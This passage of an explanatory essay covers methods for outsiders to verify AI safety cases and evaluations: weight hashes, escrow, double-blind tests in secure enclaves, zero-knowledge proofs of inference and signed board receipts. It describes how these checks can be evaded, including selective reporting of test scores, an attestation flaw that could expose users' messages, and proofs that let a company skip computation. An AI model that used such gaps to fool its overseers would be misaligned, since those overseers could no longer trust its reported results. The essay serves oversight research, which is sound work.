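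3. The company puts an exact copy of the deployed model in escrow, to be revealed on terms it has fixed in advance. One possible condition is that public models have already overtaken it on every risk that the company tracks. Outsiders could then check the hash and the transcripts.

Until the model is revealed, cryptographic proofs could show that it produced particular outputs.

Publishing a hash of the model's weights is by far the easiest part. A company could start with its next model, and the hash would identify the model more precisely than the snapshot names OpenAI already uses. But it wouldn't cover the system prompt or the safety filters, so the company would have to hash those too. Customers would also have to trust that the model answering them is the one with the published hash.

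The escrow would be much harder to arrange. Whoever held copies of several companies' best models would be an obvious target for thieves. Somebody would also have to decide when public models had overtaken the one in escrow, and the company might disagree. Tang doesn't name anyone who could hold the models or any company that has accepted the plan.

Despite the post's title, its three steps deal more with models and tests than with the text of a safety case. But if the safety case includes the hashes of the model and the test transcripts, the root in the public log fixes the argument, the model and the evidence together.

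### Tests in secure hardware

Tang's second step builds on structured transparency, in which organisations agree on a question and get the answer without showing each other the underlying data. OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, has developed tools for it since 2017. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes early pilots in 2023, in which outside researchers studied Twitter, LinkedIn and the French video platform Dailymotion.

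AI companies and evaluators have a similar problem. If an evaluator sends her questions to the company's model in the usual way, the company can see them, and they may end up in the training data for its next model. If the company gives her the model instead, it risks losing its most valuable property.

A secure enclave lets them meet halfway. This is a sealed part of a computer, whose chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. The chip also contains secret numbers from the factory, which it uses to sign a hash of all the software running in the enclave. This signed statement is called an attestation. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a test works:

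1. One party starts the enclave, and both ask it for an attestation.
2. Each party checks the manufacturer's signature and compares the hash with that of the software it expects.
3. The company sends in the model and the evaluator sends in her questions, both encrypted.
4. Each party reviews the other's code and approves it. Either can hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list that can't send data out.
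5. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the parties have chosen, and shuts down.

The comparison in the second step depends on reproducible builds. A signed hash shows only that the enclave is running some particular program. If the program's source code is public and the build is reproducible, anyone can compile the code and get an identical file with the same hash. A single person who gets a different hash can expose a substitution. Tang says reproducible builds are the norm for proprietary operating systems, but this seems overstated, because outsiders need the source code to repeat a build.

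Google tried the method in the summer of 2026. Two outside organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, on one graphics processor (GPU) in Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an AI auditing non-profit, used unreleased prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons on topics such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, an earlier trial in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

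Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, on Google DeepMind's website, that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Relying on this claim still requires some trust in Google. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that some of Google's code was proprietary, so the parties couldn't inspect all of it or limit it to the agreed operations. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, and Google's own services signed and checked the attestation.

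Enclaves are supposed to protect people from a dishonest cloud provider, which could cheat only with the chipmaker's help. In this test, the cloud provider also owned the model, so a test on another company's cloud, with an independent attestation service, would be more convincing.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, but this figure comes from earlier work by the chipmaker Nvidia, not from the pilot. They say the bottleneck was the human work on legal agreements and code review. That work should take less time and effort once companies have standard contracts and code.

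The pilot gave the public a method but no safety results. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI sent Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score for the model.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that would give the public more information. The enclave signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data to the result, and the statement goes into a transparency log. When customers later use the model in another enclave, each answer comes with evidence that it was produced by the model that got that result. This would provide the complete link from safety document to model on sale that Abraham and Bucknall couldn't find at any developer.

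The prototype was expensive. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta, on ordinary processors because the enclave couldn't use a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU with no enclave. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 for the uncompressed model. Schnabl and colleagues think a version with suitable GPUs might cost five times as much as ordinary use.

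*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, says that secure hardware generally can't yet run the most powerful models in practice, because their weights take up several terabytes of memory. Secure hardware also offers little protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the machine.

Attestations can also be wrong. When the security company Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system for running AI on private messages, it found a flaw that could have let an attacker read users' messages while the attestation still looked valid. Meta has fixed the flaw, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). One precaution is to run the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers and compare the results. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes the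 model and the questions less safe, since an attacker can steal them by breaking just one enclave.

### Proofs of test results

Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust a chipmaker. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing everything that went into it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) first demonstrated this for test results. The company keeps the model's weights secret but publishes a hash of them, the model's score, and a proof that a model with this hash achieved the score.

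A customer who later gets a suspicious answer can challenge the company to prove that the same model produced it. The company can make the proof afterwards, so the model can answer at normal speed. South and colleagues used small models, such as one that recognises handwritten digits and a copy of GPT-2.

The main problem is how long the proofs take to make. The figures in the table come from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026). The three papers used different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable.

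| Method | Model | Time to make a proof | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve, as tested in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large | 526 seconds | The model's text was only 16 tokens long |
| zkLLM, as tested in *Towards Verifiable AI* | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds | Proves a simplified version of the model's arithmetic |
| Lighter method in *Towards Verifiable AI* | Llama-2-7B | A few milliseconds | Weaker guarantees, and the proof reveals some weights |
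| FlashProve-Next, by Song | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds | Lets some cheating through |

If a test had 1,000 questions and each needed one zkLLM proof, making the proofs one after another would take about four and a half days. That might be acceptable for an important safety test, but Llama-2-7B is tiny by the standards of 2026. Proofs for larger models would take much longer.

Zero-knowledge systems have usually proved the calculations of a version of the model that uses whole numbers. Customers use a version with faster, less exact arithmetic, which can give different answers, so an honest company might be unable to prove an answer its model really gave. Song tries to solve this by checking random samples of the original calculation and allowing for normal rounding errors. At the default setting, a company could skip just under half of the computation on every answer and still pass. Lowering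 that share to a tenth would make the proofs require about 6.6 times the resources. Song, an independent researcher and the paper's only author, reported these results himself.

A simpler check is to run the same questions through the model again and compare the answers. This requires the weights, so it would suit an embedded evaluator or a regulator better than a customer. Small differences in how GPUs add numbers can also change the answers, though the AViD summary mentions a prototype that deals with this.

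The summary also says that real-time proofs for frontier models are becoming plausible "in coming years", and that Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that would tie a model's outputs to a specific set of weights. If the prototype works, customers could check whether they were using the model described in a system card. The commitment covers the outputs of Anthropic's models but not its risk reports.

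### What an unchanged document can still hide

None of these methods can show that a safety document is correct. If a company wrongly claims that its model can't help make a biological weapon, a hash can only show that the text hasn't changed. Attested tests and proofs give more protection because they make a false score much harder to publish, but a real score on an easy test may provide very little evidence of how dangerous the model is.

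Secure enclaves can't show that a document is complete. Trask and colleagues give the example of an AI company that tried 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the best result. MINT Research identifies the company as Meta. An enclave could have attested to that score, and readers still wouldn't have known about the other 26. For outsiders to catch this kind of selection, a company would have to log its planned tests before running them and then account for every one. An auditor could compare the log with the company's internal records.

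Finally, a log can't show which version the decision-makers read. A company could log a careful 100-page safety case one morning and give its board ten optimistic slides that afternoon, and both documents would be genuine and correctly dated.

### Escrow and signed receipts

A hash also doesn't force a company to publish anything. After a serious accident, the company could refuse to release the safety case or say it had lost the random values. Escrow would help. The company would give a full copy, including the random values, to an independent holder such as a regulator, law firm or evaluator. The holder would check the copy against the root in the log and release it when an agreed condition was met.

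A fixed date is the simplest condition for releasing the document, because nobody can argue about whether it has arrived. Releasing it after a serious incident would be more useful, but the company might dispute that the incident was serious or that its model caused it. The holder could let a court or a regulator decide.

Documents are much easier to hold in escrow than models because they are small and many of their secrets become less valuable as the model ages. A thief could still use a current description of the company's safeguards, so the company could encrypt the escrowed copy and divide the key among five holders, any three of whom could open it together. Under California's law, by contrast, companies hold the unredacted documents themselves.

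Signed receipts could help establish what the board received. In the example above, each director would sign a short statement on 3 March giving the safety case's root and arrival time. After the vote, the company would record the decision with the hashes of the safety case and the receipts, and timestamp that record before the release. Nobody can compute the hash of a document that doesn't exist yet, so the record must be later than the documents it lists. Outsiders could then confirm that the directors had signed for the safety case before the model came out. Google DeepMind could have settled most of the doubts about its 2025 safety case this way.

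Song objects to receipts that an AI company signs for its own model's answers, because they come from the party that customers are trying to check. The objection partly applies here, since directors and executives may both want to defend a bad decision. A receipt from an outside reviewer is therefore better evidence. She could sign the root, the date she received the document and a hash of her comments. In the example, her receipt would show that she received the document on 8 March, so everyone could see that the board had voted without her advice.

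No AI company's board appears to sign receipts like these. They would be easy to introduce, but a director can sign for a document without opening it. Minutes or interviews might show whether the directors discussed the safety case. If they relied on slides instead, the company should log the slides and include their hash in the receipt.
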